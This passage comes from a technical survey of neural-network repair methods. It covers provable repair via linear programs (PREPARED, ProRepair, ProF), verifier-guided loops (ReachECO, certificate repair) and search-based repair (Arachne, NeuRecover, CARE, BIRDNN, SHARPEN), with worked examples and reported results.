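In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair BERT and DistilBERT, two transformers that classify text. They argue that the last layer allows too little freedom for repair when there are only two labels, and that in text models the solver destroys the generalization that PRoViT gains from fine-tuning. WARP therefore changes the second-to-last layer. It estimates the effect of a weight change from the gradient, uses a quadratic program (a squared objective with linear constraints) to find a small change, and repeats the process from the new weights.

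WARP doesn't constrain the neurons' states, so its estimates hold only approximately. It stops when the actual network classifies every repair input correctly by a set margin. The guarantee therefore comes from running the network on those inputs, as it does for fine-tuning that continues until the network classifies them all correctly.

WARP corrected all the repair inputs in four experiments, each with 47 to 108 sentences or sentence pairs altered to fool the classifier. On movie-review sentiment, accuracy on other altered sentences rose from 22% to 69% for DistilBERT and from 23% to 65% for BERT, higher than with fine-tuning. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy reached only 44% and 48%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

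The repair lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points on ordinary text that the networks had classified perfectly just before it. In three of the four experiments, fine-tuning all the layers also corrected every repair input and reduced accuracy on ordinary text less. The repair caused this drop even though Hsu and colleagues had included 200 to 800 ordinary examples in the quadratic program as constraints, all of which the repaired networks still classified correctly. Without these constraints, accuracy on other ordinary text fell almost to zero.

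## Repairing regions whose corners cannot be listed

A color CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. If every number can vary slightly, the possible images form a box with 2³⁰⁷² corners, and APRNN would need all of them. According to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, even for one 16-dimensional region, APRNN's linear program had over a billion coefficients and needed 200 GB of memory.

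Yet a lower and an upper limit for each input, 6,144 numbers in all, describe the photograph's box completely. One way to repair the network over the whole box is to carry these limits through it as expressions in the unknown weights, so that a single linear program covers every image in the box. The other is to repair the network on a few failing inputs, have a verifier search the box for more, and repeat until it finds none.

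### Limits that depend on the unknown weights

When the weights are fixed, simple arithmetic turns limits on a layer's inputs into limits on its outputs, which then serve as input limits for the next layer. Many verifiers work this way. In a repair the weights are unknown, so Tao and Thakur's tool PREPARED makes the limits unknowns in the linear program.

Take an input x that can lie anywhere between a and b, and multiply it by an unknown weight w. For any given w, the product xw changes at a constant rate as x increases, so its largest value is at one end of the interval, either aw or bw. Which end it is depends on the sign of w, and nobody knows that sign before solving the program. PREPARED therefore introduces an unknown v for the upper limit and requires

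v ≥ aw and v ≥ bw.

If v is at least aw and at least bw, it is at least as large as every possible product, whatever the sign of w. Both inequalities are linear because a and b are known numbers. A lower limit must likewise be at most aw and at most bw. Adding the limits for all the inputs, plus the bias, gives limits L and U on the sum entering the neuron. These are the tightest limits for a box, because its inputs vary independently and can all take their worst values at once.

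The sum then passes through a ReLU, whose output never falls when its input rises. The highest output is therefore the larger of U and 0, and its upper limit P must satisfy P ≥ U and P ≥ 0. The lowest output is the larger of L and 0, so a lower limit p is valid if p ≤ L or p ≤ 0. A linear program can't express that "or", so PREPARED sets p = cL, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. This limit is valid because cL is at most L when L is positive and at most 0 when L is negative, though it may be lower than necessary.

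### One neuron worked in full

Consider the neuron ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b = 0, where x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Its output reaches 4 at the point (2, 1), and the specification allows at most 3. The constraints are

v₁ ≥ w₁, v₁ ≥ 2w₁, v₂ ≥ −w₂, v₂ ≥ w₂,

U = v₁ + v₂ + b, P ≥ U, P ≥ 0 and P ≤ 3.

The upper limit has to fall by 1. Lowering w₁ by d reduces it by 2d, while lowering w₂ or b by d reduces it by d. The smallest repair in the l₁ norm therefore lowers w₁ to 0.5. In the l∞ norm, the smallest repair lowers all three parameters by 0.25, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 0.75 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 3. Both repairs are correct on the whole rectangle. This rectangle has only four corners, but with n inputs the method needs 2n inequalities for the products instead of one set of constraints for each of 2ⁿ corners.

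Both inequalities for v₂ are necessary. Without v₂ ≥ −w₂, the solver could set both w₂ and v₂ to −1, although the product is 1 at x₂ = −1.

The constant c matters when the specification also sets a minimum, such as an output of at least 0.5. With c = 0, the lower limit p is always zero, so the program has no solution. Setting c = 1 lets the solver succeed by raising L to 0.5, for example with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and b = 0. But c = 1 is a poor choice for a neuron that stays off, because it gives a negative lower limit for an output that is never below zero.

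### Why later weights stay fixed

In the next layer, the limits on the inputs are already unknowns. To avoid multiplying them by unknown weights, PREPARED lets the weights change in only one layer and, in later layers, changes only the biases, as APRNN does. The later weights are therefore fixed and their signs are known, so the upper limit of each product is a linear expression: the weight times the input's upper limit if the weight is positive, or times the input's lower limit if it is negative.

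Unlike APRNN, PREPARED lets neurons switch on and off, and the repaired network need not be linear on the region. Tao and Thakur also derive rules for tanh, sigmoid and ELU, a smoothed variant of ReLU. The layers before the freed layer don't change, so an ordinary verifier can compute bounds on their outputs. The linear program then covers only the last few layers, which makes large networks manageable.

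To guarantee label l, the program requires the lower limit of y_l to exceed the upper limit of every other output. If the specification contains an "or", PREPARED uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A MILP can express the two permitted aircraft advisories from earlier sections, but solving it is no longer guaranteed to take polynomial time.

Every solution meets the specification, so the method is sound. It isn't complete, because the limits can be too wide. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates this with a network whose inputs lie in 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 8 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

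h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂).

The neurons h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14, but not both at once, because one reaches it only at x₂ = 1 and the other only at x₂ = −1. The output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. Treating the neurons as independent gives a lower limit of −1.8, while the true minimum is −0.6. If the output had to be non-negative and only its bias could change, raising the bias by 0.6 would be enough, but a repair based on these limits would raise it by 1.8. In other cases the limits are so wide that the program has no solution, although a repair exists.

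### What PREPARED repaired

Tao and Thakur first tested PREPARED on 423 pairs from the 2022 competition for network verifiers, each consisting of a network and a property that it violates. With a limit of ten minutes per pair, PREPARED repaired all 423 and never took more than 45 seconds. Two procedures they built for comparison, which alternate an older editing method with a verifier, repaired 185 and 117.

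In a second test, each of 66 networks had to satisfy all its properties at once, with a limit of one hour. PREPARED repaired 62, and the two rival methods repaired 45 and 48. The gap was smaller than in the first test because of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which made up 42 of the 66. The rivals repaired 38 and 40 of these, but had solved only 0 and 5 of 47 ACAS Xu problems in the first test, which had a ten-minute limit. That limit may therefore partly explain their low scores in the first test. On the other 24 networks, PREPARED succeeded 20 times and the rivals 7 and 8.

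The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so nobody knows how these repairs affected the networks' other behavior. The program allowed each parameter to change by up to 10. A classifier can satisfy a single robustness property by giving every input the same label, so the number of successful repairs alone is little evidence of their quality.

For image classifiers, Tao and Thakur could measure how much repair hurt performance on other inputs. They repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17.2 million parameters and one with 51.9 million for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. For each network, they chose 50 misclassified foggy images and required the correct label throughout a box around each one. PREPARED met all the requirements. Accuracy on ordinary images fell 4.0 points from 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points from 28.9% on TinyImageNet. The share of ordinary images provably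 classified correctly throughout a surrounding box fell 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on TinyImageNet.

The boxes were very small. On CIFAR-10, each color value could vary by half a step on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. Such a box contains no other image that a file can store, so in practice the proof adds little to a check of the foggy image itself, unless earlier processing rescales or filters the images. On TinyImageNet the limit was one full step, so those boxes contain other images.

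The text experiments used a 12-layer BERT classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The perturbations could change each of the numbers that represent the words by at most 0.0001 in the first test and 0.0005 in the second. These changes are probably too small to cover replacing one word with another. After repair with PREPARED, the classifier was provably robust on all 66 sentences in the first test and all 26 in the second, but it had already been provably robust on 60 of the 66 and at least 24 of the 26. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5% in the first test and 82.4% in the second.

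The image and text repairs changed only the output layer, so they show that the method can work on top of a large network but didn't use the rules for carrying limits through later layers. In a smaller experiment, Tao and Thakur trained a network to model the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then changed three layers so that its predictions conserve mass for every input in the convex hull of the training data, meaning every weighted average of those inputs. The average violation on test data fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulated data. The prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

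### Moving the features instead of the decision

If a repair changes only the last layers, a difficult specification can require large changes to them. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* presents ProRepair, which changes the early layers instead. The early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its *features*, from which the last layers compute the label. The *preimage* of the specification is the set of features that produce an acceptable label.

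ProRepair works as follows:

1. Find inputs that violate the specification.
2. Keep the last layers fixed and construct a small box of features inside the preimage.
3. Adjust the early layers to reduce a bound on the distance between the faulty inputs' features and that box.
4. Run a verifier on each input region. If the proof fails, split the region along one input and repeat the repair on the parts.

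Splitting helps because smaller regions give tighter limits. In the two-neuron example, cutting the region at x₂ = 0 raises the computed lower limit from −1.8 to −1.2 on each half. The verifier provides the final guarantee, so the repair steps don't need their own proofs.

In one case study on removing a backdoor, APRNN's repair lowered accuracy by nearly 40%, compared with 1.5% for ProRepair. Across all tests with finite lists of inputs, ProRepair was 5 to 2,000 times faster than earlier provable methods. For regions, it could handle 18 times as many dimensions as the best of them. It also did much better on safety properties, as mentioned earlier, but the paper's table of earlier methods omits PREPARED, which had already repaired all 47 ACAS Xu problems in its own test. ProRepair's verifier also limits the size of network it can repair. According to the paper, verifiers of this type can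 handle networks of up to around 100,000 neurons.

### Fairness as a property of a region

A common definition of individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as age or gender, receive the same decision. A broader definition also covers people who differ slightly in other attributes. The people similar to a given applicant then form a region, and a fair classifier must give everyone in it the same decision.

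*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* presents ProF, which repairs fairness violations in two steps. It first uses gradient descent to narrow the limits on the features across each region, so that the last layer receives more similar features for similar people. It then changes the last layer with a MILP, which can encode the requirement that the network either accept everyone in a region or reject everyone. To avoid the wide limits in the two-neuron example, ProF writes the limits as expressions in the inputs, which preserves the connection between the neurons.

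On four datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93% across the whole dataset and 93.16% across the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. ProF's figures are averages according to the paper's introduction but maximums according to its abstract. These results also measure generalization, because the proof covers only the regions around the people in the repair set. A classifier that gave everyone the same answer would be perfectly fair under this definition, so accuracy needs a separate check. To guard against this outcome, ProF includes the ordinary training error on a small sample of data in its first step.

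Methods for repairing gradients do not yet cover regions. Tao and Thakur leave them to future work in ProGrad, their gradient repair tool. In one example, the gradient of a trained network had to stay between −x and x for x from 0 to 3π. The gradient broke these limits at 4.30% of the tested points before repair and at none afterward, but the test doesn't prove that it stays within them between those points. In another example, ProGrad changed a ResNet152 classifier so that its explanation for a noisy photograph of a stingray exactly matched the one for the clean photograph.

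### Alternating between repair and verification

The second approach doesn't need limits that depend on unknown weights, because the weights are fixed whenever the verifier runs. The loop is simple:

1. Ask the verifier whether the network meets the specification on the whole region.
2. If it finds a proof, stop and return the network.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add it to a list.
4. Repair the network on every input in the list, then return to the first step.

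Any pointwise method, including fine-tuning, can do the repair, and the result is sound if the verifier is. Goldberger and colleagues ran this loop on an ACAS Xu network and stopped it after several days. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and others later built SpecRepair (2022), a tool based on counterexample-guided repair.

The loop may never end, even when a repair exists. Suppose a network computes x + b, where b is initially zero, and its output must be at most zero for every x from 0 to 1. The smallest correct repair is b = −1. If the verifier always returns the midpoint of the faulty interval, it first returns 0.5, and the smallest repair for that point is b = −0.5. It then returns 0.75, followed by 0.875, and b approaches −1 without ever reaching it. A verifier that returned the worst violation, at x = 1, would end the loop after one repair.

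A safety margin also solves the problem. If the output at every listed input must be at most −0.01, each new counterexample lies more than 0.01 beyond the previous one, so the loop ends within 100 rounds. The same idea works for larger networks, provided the weights stay within fixed limits and the outputs depend continuously on them. Each earlier network violated the specification at some listed input where every later network meets it with the full margin. The weights of any two of these networks therefore differ by at least some minimum distance, and only finitely many such sets of weights fit within the limits. The loop ends with either a proof or a list of inputs that the pointwise method can't repair. This argument gives no useful limit on the running time, since the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

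It also assumes that the verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, and that each repair succeeds on the entire list. Fast verifiers sometimes find neither, which leaves the loop with nothing to repair. Fine-tuning may correct one input and break another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Boetius and others to say that a loop using fine-tuning is not guaranteed to terminate or make progress.

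### How well the loop works in practice

The rivals that Tao and Thakur built for PREPARED are a useful test of the loop. To save time, they searched for counterexamples with a fast heuristic and ran the verifier only when the heuristic found none. One rival used DL2, which adds a penalty for violating a logical constraint to the training error. Two others used SABR and STAPS, training methods designed to make networks provably robust. The table shows the results for the 50 foggy images and the accuracy on ordinary ones.

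| Method | CIFAR-10: boxes proved, accuracy, time | TinyImageNet: boxes proved, accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0, 79.2% | 0, 28.9% |
| PREPARED | 50, 75.3%, 88 s | 50, 28.2%, 663 s |
| DL2 and verifier | 50, 73.6%, 4,780 s | 47, 22.8%, stopped at 4 hours |
| SABR and verifier | 50, 57.1%, 38 s | 50, 20.2%, 230 s |
| STAPS and verifier | 50, 57.4%, 15 s | 50, 20.8%, 112 s |

The loop is thus not necessarily slow. SABR and STAPS finished sooner than PREPARED on both networks, but they lowered accuracy by about 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 9 on TinyImageNet. They generalized better. On TinyImageNet, the networks they repaired classified 191 or 192 of 200 related foggy images correctly, compared with 149 for PREPARED. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 197 to 200 against 189. Tao and Thakur tried several learning rates and other settings for each competing method,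 so careless tuning probably does not explain the lost accuracy.

### Controllers that fail several steps later

A controller chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, so the action that causes an accident may come long before the accident. For example, a car may be going too fast to stop while it is still some distance from an obstacle, and correcting the last action before the crash would not prevent it.

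Kresse and colleagues adapt the loop to this problem in a tool called ReachECO. They use controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. The verifier starts from a set of initial states and computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach next. If a box touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. It also records states from which every available action eventually fails, so it doesn't have to search them again.

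Corrections for different failures can conflict because each cell allows only one action. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe alternatives it finds and uses a constraint solver to choose one action per cell, so that together they satisfy every requirement. It then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates if there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps and the constraint solver always finds an assignment when one exists. They also prove that it finds a safe controller if one exists under the verifier's approximation, but this guarantee requires trying every action. They call this exhaustive search largely aspirational because there may be too many actions to try.

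In the main experiment, ReachECO repaired five cruise controllers so that they provably never hit the car ahead, no matter how long they run. This took 19 seconds on average and changed 13% of the controllers' actions. When it was given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8%. With the same information, a loop that used fine-tuning on controllers of the same type took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Without that information, fine-tuning didn't make any controller safe in every simulation. Kresse and colleagues also tried a REASSURE patch on a conventional ReLU controller. It changed only 1.2% of the actions, but their verifier couldn't check the patched architecture, so they had no proof that it was safe.

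In another task, a simulated car had no accident in 1,000 test runs, yet the verifier couldn't prove it safe. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. Some of those cells may have contained rare failures that the tests missed, while others may have been safe and looked dangerous only because of the verifier's approximation. All of these systems have few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge.

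### Repairing the proof of safety

Sometimes the network that needs repair is used to prove that another network is safe. Such a network computes a *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a number to every state. B must be at most zero at the starting states and positive at every unsafe state. Each step from a safe state x must lead to a state x′ with B(x′) ≤ λB(x), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If B(x) is at most zero, B(x′) is too, so a system that begins in a starting state can never reach an unsafe state.

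In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) address new obstacles that appear after deployment, where the old certificate may not be positive. They draw a box around the obstacle and repair the certificate only inside it, then check that the new and old certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box. The certificate is a neural network whose output is linear in the weights of its last layer, so with the controller held fixed, the three conditions become a linear program.

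These conditions cover infinitely many states, but Lv and colleagues avoid both the corners and the loop by using a grid. Suppose a quantity changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point. If the quantity is at most −0.02 at every grid point, it is at most zero everywhere. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten points along each axis give 100 grid points in two dimensions and 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

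If the linear program fails, the method also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both networks inside the box. The method succeeded on four small control problems with five new obstacles each. The linear program alone was never enough for the first obstacle, which required local retraining on two of the problems. It was usually enough for later obstacles, where the method could start from a certificate it had already repaired.

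Lv and colleagues report that their method is 17.3 times faster than full retraining, but this is an average over only three cases, with speedups of about 3, 22 and 26. In the other cases, full retraining didn't finish within two hours. After five obstacles had been added, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controller, which had no guarantee of avoiding the new obstacles.

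### Choosing an approach

For a large classifier with small boxes around its inputs, a linear program with limits on the last layer is the better first attempt. Its running time is predictable, it keeps the change small, and in the experiments it preserved more accuracy than the loop. Before setting it up, an engineer can run a verifier on the unchanged early layers to check the limits it computes. If they are wide, the linear program will probably fail or make unnecessarily large changes, and splitting the region or freeing an earlier layer may help.

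The loop is more suitable when the limits remain too wide or the repair has to change many layers at once. It needs a verifier that can reach a definite answer for networks of that size in minutes, because the verifier may have to run many times. The engineer should require a margin at each counterexample, ask for the worst violation if the verifier can find it, and set a time limit. Including ordinary inputs in each round of repair can reduce the loss of accuracy.

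The choice of method may also depend on which software is available. ProRepair, ProF and ReachECO are public, but intellectual-property restrictions prevented Tao and Thakur from releasing PREPARED's code when they published the paper. An engineer without the code could still write PREPARED's constraints for the output layer, which need only the product rule and an ordinary linear-programming solver. A separate verifier can then check the result and catch programming mistakes or rounding errors in the solver.

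## Searching for better weights without a proof

Software-testing researchers often repair a network by trial and error. They pick a few suspicious weights, try new values for them, run each candidate network, and keep the one that does best. As in automated program repair, tests guide the search. Inputs the network gets wrong serve as failing tests, and inputs it gets right serve as passing ones. This method needs no linear constraints, so it works with almost any architecture, but it doesn't produce a proof.

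Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the recipe in Arachne, the first section's example of a typical tool. The version described in that section searches by differential evolution, but the 2019 preprint, which supplies the results below, uses *particle swarm optimisation*.

### Choosing which weights to change

Arachne changes only the weights that lead into the output layer, because a change to an earlier layer is likely to affect more inputs. It gives each of these weights two scores on the failing inputs:

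- The *gradient loss* is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- The *forward impact* is the weight multiplied by the value passing through it, which is the weight's contribution to the output.

For each failing input, Arachne keeps the 20 weights with the highest gradient loss. From this pool it selects the *Pareto front*, the weights that no other candidate beats on both scores. With five failing inputs, this reduced 100 candidates to about five on average.

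In the two-input network from the first section, the mislabelled point (3, 4) has hidden values h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. Because h₁ is zero, the two output weights on h₁ score zero on both measures. Ignoring signs, each of the two output weights on h₂ has a gradient loss of 1.96 and a forward impact of 2, so Arachne would select these two weights.

### One step of a particle swarm

A *particle* is a list of proposed values for the selected weights. Arachne starts with 100 particles at random locations, drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the layer's existing weights. In each round, a particle at location x updates its velocity v and then moves:

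v ← χ(v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)), then x ← x + v.

Here p is the best location that this particle has visited, and g is the best that any particle has visited. For each weight, the search separately draws r₁ and r₂ at random between 0 and φ = 4.1. The damping factor χ equals 2/(φ − 2 + √(φ² − 4φ)), or about 0.73. In the standard form of this rule, the upper limits of r₁ and r₂ add up to 4.1. The preprint uses 4.1 for each, which makes the steps more erratic, but the preprint also limits the velocity. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten in a row without improvement.

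The best location is the one with the highest fitness, which Sohn and colleagues define as

(number fixed + 1)/(loss on failing inputs + 1) + (number intact + 1)/(loss on passing inputs + 1).

The loss terms reward progress that hasn't yet changed any label.

Suppose the only passing input in the small network is (1, 0), which has hidden values (1, 2) and correct label 2. The unrepaired network's cross-entropy loss is 4.02 on (3, 4) and 0.13 on (1, 0), so its fitness is 1/5.02 + 2/1.13 = 1.97.

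Now take a particle at (−0.3, 0.3), which proposes these values in place of the current weights −1 and 1 on h₂. Its velocity is (0.5, 0.5), its own best location is (0.1, 0), and the swarm's best is (0.2, −0.3). Let both random numbers be 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second. The new velocities are

0.73 × (0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5) = 1.02 for the first weight, and

0.73 × (0.5 + 2 × (−0.3) + 2 × (−0.6)) = −0.95 for the second.

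The particle moves to (0.72, −0.65). The outputs for (3, 4) become 1.44 and −1.30, so the network now gives it label 1, as required. But the outputs for (1, 0) become 2.44 and −2.30, so it wrongly gets label 1 too. The fitness is 2/1.06 + 1/5.75 = 2.06, higher than before the repair, and the particle's location becomes the swarm's new best.

The fitness function penalizes repairs that break inputs but does not rule them out. It also has no term for the size of the change, so Arachne does not search for a minimal repair.

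### What Arachne fixed and what it broke

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on image classifiers for Fashion-MNIST clothing, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. They stopped training early to leave more errors, so the networks classified 85% to 87% of their training images correctly. Each run then tried to fix one misclassified training image, with 200 correctly classified ones as passing inputs. Arachne succeeded in 20% of 30 runs on clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. When it changed randomly chosen weights instead, it never succeeded.

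In the next test, each run received five images that the network had misclassified in the same way, such as cats labelled as dogs. Success rates rose as high as 83%, but a run counted as a success if it fixed at least one of the five and broke none of the 200. Arachne fixed about half of the five cat images on average. The repair carried over to other images, with the number of cats labelled as dogs falling by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data.

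For comparison, Sohn and colleagues continued ordinary training (fine-tuning) on the same failing and passing images. The table gives the average number of test images, out of 10,000, that each method fixed and broke when targeting the most frequent mistake.

| Classifier | Arachne: fixed, broken | Fine-tuning: fixed, broken |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 67, 89 | 141, 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 106, 98 | 549, 452 |

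On clothing images, Arachne introduced more errors than it fixed. On CIFAR-10, it corrected the classification of 90 cat images but caused errors on 51 dog images that had been classified correctly, which suggests that it mostly moved the boundary between the two labels. Fine-tuning had a better net result but changed about five times as many answers, spread over many labels. Fine-tuning's advantage is somewhat inflated because Sohn and colleagues used the test images to decide when to stop it.

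This damage barely showed up in the 200 passing images, where the average share that Arachne broke rounds to zero. The search had selected its patches partly for keeping those images correct, so they could not provide a fair estimate of the damage to other images.

Damage also accumulates over repeated repairs. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to repair a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier on 20 misclassified images, one after another. Arachne fixed 15 of them and again broke none of its passing images, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. Sohn and colleagues therefore present Arachne as a temporary patch until proper retraining is possible.

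### Using the training history

Arachne selects weights only by their effect on failing inputs, so it may select weights on which many correct answers depend. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) is designed to avoid this by comparing the network with a copy saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier. During that epoch, the network's answers went from right to wrong for some images and from wrong to right for others. NeuRecover looks for weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the images that went wrong, then excludes those that also strongly affect the images that improved.

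NeuRecover also replaces the counts in Arachne's fitness function with percentages. With counts, many failing inputs can outweigh a few passing ones. This change may have mattered more than the training history. After NeuRecover repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier with the VGG16 architecture, the classifier misclassified 4.1% of the test images it had previously classified correctly. That figure was 6.1% without the step that protects improved images and 18.7% with Arachne's fitness function.

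Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with their own reimplementation of Arachne, whose code was not public at the time. Across 18 tests, Arachne broke up to 40% of the correct answers and NeuRecover at most 10%, although Arachne broke fewer in six of the tests. The team also retrained the networks from scratch with the failing images added. Retraining fixed more errors and reached higher accuracy than NeuRecover on all nine networks with reported retraining results, while NeuRecover lowered accuracy on seven of them.

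Percentages understate the damage, because a good classifier has far more correct answers to break than errors to fix. The table below converts the VGG16 classifier's rates into approximate numbers of images. The classifier began with 8,088 correct answers and 1,912 errors on the test set.

| Method | Repairing any error: fixed, broken | Repairing cats: cats fixed, images broken |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 320, 330 | 16, 40 |
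| Arachne | 209, 308 | 113, 301 |
| Retraining | 692, 409 | 59, 400 |

When the target was cats labelled as dogs, NeuRecover corrected 16 cat images but broke 40 others, only 0.5% of the correct answers. It also fixed some errors on other labels, so overall accuracy rose slightly. Tokui and colleagues argue that breaking few correct answers can matter more than high accuracy, because in safety work engineers may have to investigate every new failure. These results favor retraining if a team can tolerate some new errors and has the original training data, which retraining requires.

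### Finding neurons that cause the fault

CARE, from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, ranks neurons by experiment. It holds a neuron's output at a fixed value, runs the network on sampled inputs, and averages some measure of the fault. For a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an attacker's chosen label, the measure is that label's score. CARE then takes the top 10% of neurons and uses a particle swarm to minimise

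(1 − α) × fault rate + α × (1 − accuracy),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of accuracy. Unlike Arachne, it starts the particles at the original weights and can change several layers.

In one example, a network predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its share of favorable predictions differed by 1.3 percentage points between men and women. CARE adjusted the weights of 13 neurons and reduced the gap to 0.7 points, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Across six fairness repairs, CARE reduced such gaps by 61.9% on average.

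On three networks with backdoors, CARE reduced the attack's success rate from over 98% to less than 1%. In a separate comparison, it reduced the success rate by 99.9%, while the constraint-based NNrepair reduced it by 19.3%. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed one and used it to measure the attack's success. Since a reconstructed trigger can look different from the original, the result doesn't directly show how the repaired network responds to the attacker's own trigger.

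CARE also repaired three ACAS Xu aircraft networks. On 10,000 sampled counterexamples for each network, the violation rate fell from 100% to 0.65%, 0% and 0.01%. The first network still gave forbidden advice at about 65 of the sampled points, and the other two may still do so at points outside the sample.

Sun and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing it with other ways of selecting neurons. The table gives averages for the six fairness repairs.

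| Neurons changed | Reduction in unfairness | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by causal effect | 62% | about 1.5 points |
| Top 10% by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points |

On these tasks, the causal ranking mainly protected accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors CARE, because Sun and colleagues chose α for each network based on CARE's results and used the same values for the other selections. They also gave the search over all neurons no extra time, although it had about ten times as many neurons to adjust.

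### Imitating correct behavior

CARE has to run separate experiments for every neuron. BIRDNN, from *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), only compares each neuron's outputs on failing and passing inputs. If a neuron outputs 5 on a failing input and 1 and 2 on two passing ones, the differences are 4 and 3, so its score for that failing input is 7. BIRDNN adds up these scores over all failing inputs, then uses a particle swarm to search for better weights for the highest-scoring neurons.

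On the same three aircraft networks, BIRDNN changed ten neurons and corrected every sampled counterexample with no measured drawdown. It took 16 to 17 seconds per network, compared with 198 to 370 for CARE. Ranking the neurons took less than a tenth of a second, compared with more than half a minute for CARE.

BIRDNN can also retrain the whole network. For each failing input, it finds the passing inputs with the most similar outputs and uses their average output as the new training target. If that average violates the requirement, it uses the single closest output instead. Retraining took between 1.3 and 175 seconds on the aircraft networks, while Veritex, an earlier tool that computes the exact set of possible outputs, took from 5 seconds to more than three hours. Much of the difference arises because BIRDNN uses samples instead of computing that set, so it provides a weaker guarantee.

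### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) presents SHARPEN, which changes both the ranking and the search. Its ranking uses *Shapley values*, which game theorists devised to divide a team's result among its members. A member's value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Suppose neuron A alone contributes 1 to a wrong label's score, neuron B alone contributes 2, and together they contribute 5. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. B adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3.

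A large network has far too many possible orders to try them all, so SHARPEN approximates the values with a fast method called Deep SHAP. To locate a backdoor, it computes the values in a faulty network and a clean version of it on the same input. It first selects the layers with the largest average differences, then the neurons within them that differ most. However, a team that has a clean version may prefer to deploy it instead of repairing the faulty one.

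The search uses the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES). In each round it draws candidate patches from a many-dimensional bell curve, then shifts and reshapes the curve toward the better ones. If good patches tend to raise one weight while lowering another, later candidates will tend to do the same. A particle swarm does not record which weights should change together.

On a score combining repair and preserved accuracy, SHARPEN beat the best competing method by up to 10.56% for backdoors, 5.78% for adversarial attacks (tiny input changes that cause errors) and 11.82% for fairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%.

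### Does localisation find the fault?

These experiments can't show that a tool found the true location of a fault, because nobody knows which weights are responsible. Many different changes can correct the same input, as the earlier repairs of the small network show. Researchers can only compare the repairs that different rankings lead to.

Faults in a network's training setup, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function, are easier to study, because an engineer can identify the wrong setting and correct it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four tools that look for such faults, using both real bugs from developers' reports and faults inserted on purpose. Measured against one known fix per bug, the best average recall (the share of faults found) was 0.31, and the best average precision (the share of reported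 faults that were in the known fix) was 0.23.

Humbatova and colleagues then searched for other changes that improved each network at least as much as the known fix, training every candidate ten times to average out random variation. When they accepted these alternatives as correct, the best tool, DeepFD, reached a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.41. The results show how much a localisation score can depend on which fixes count as correct, even when engineers already know one correct fix. They are not direct evidence about rankings of weights, because the study did not test Arachne or the other tools in this section.

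### Repair with nothing newly broken

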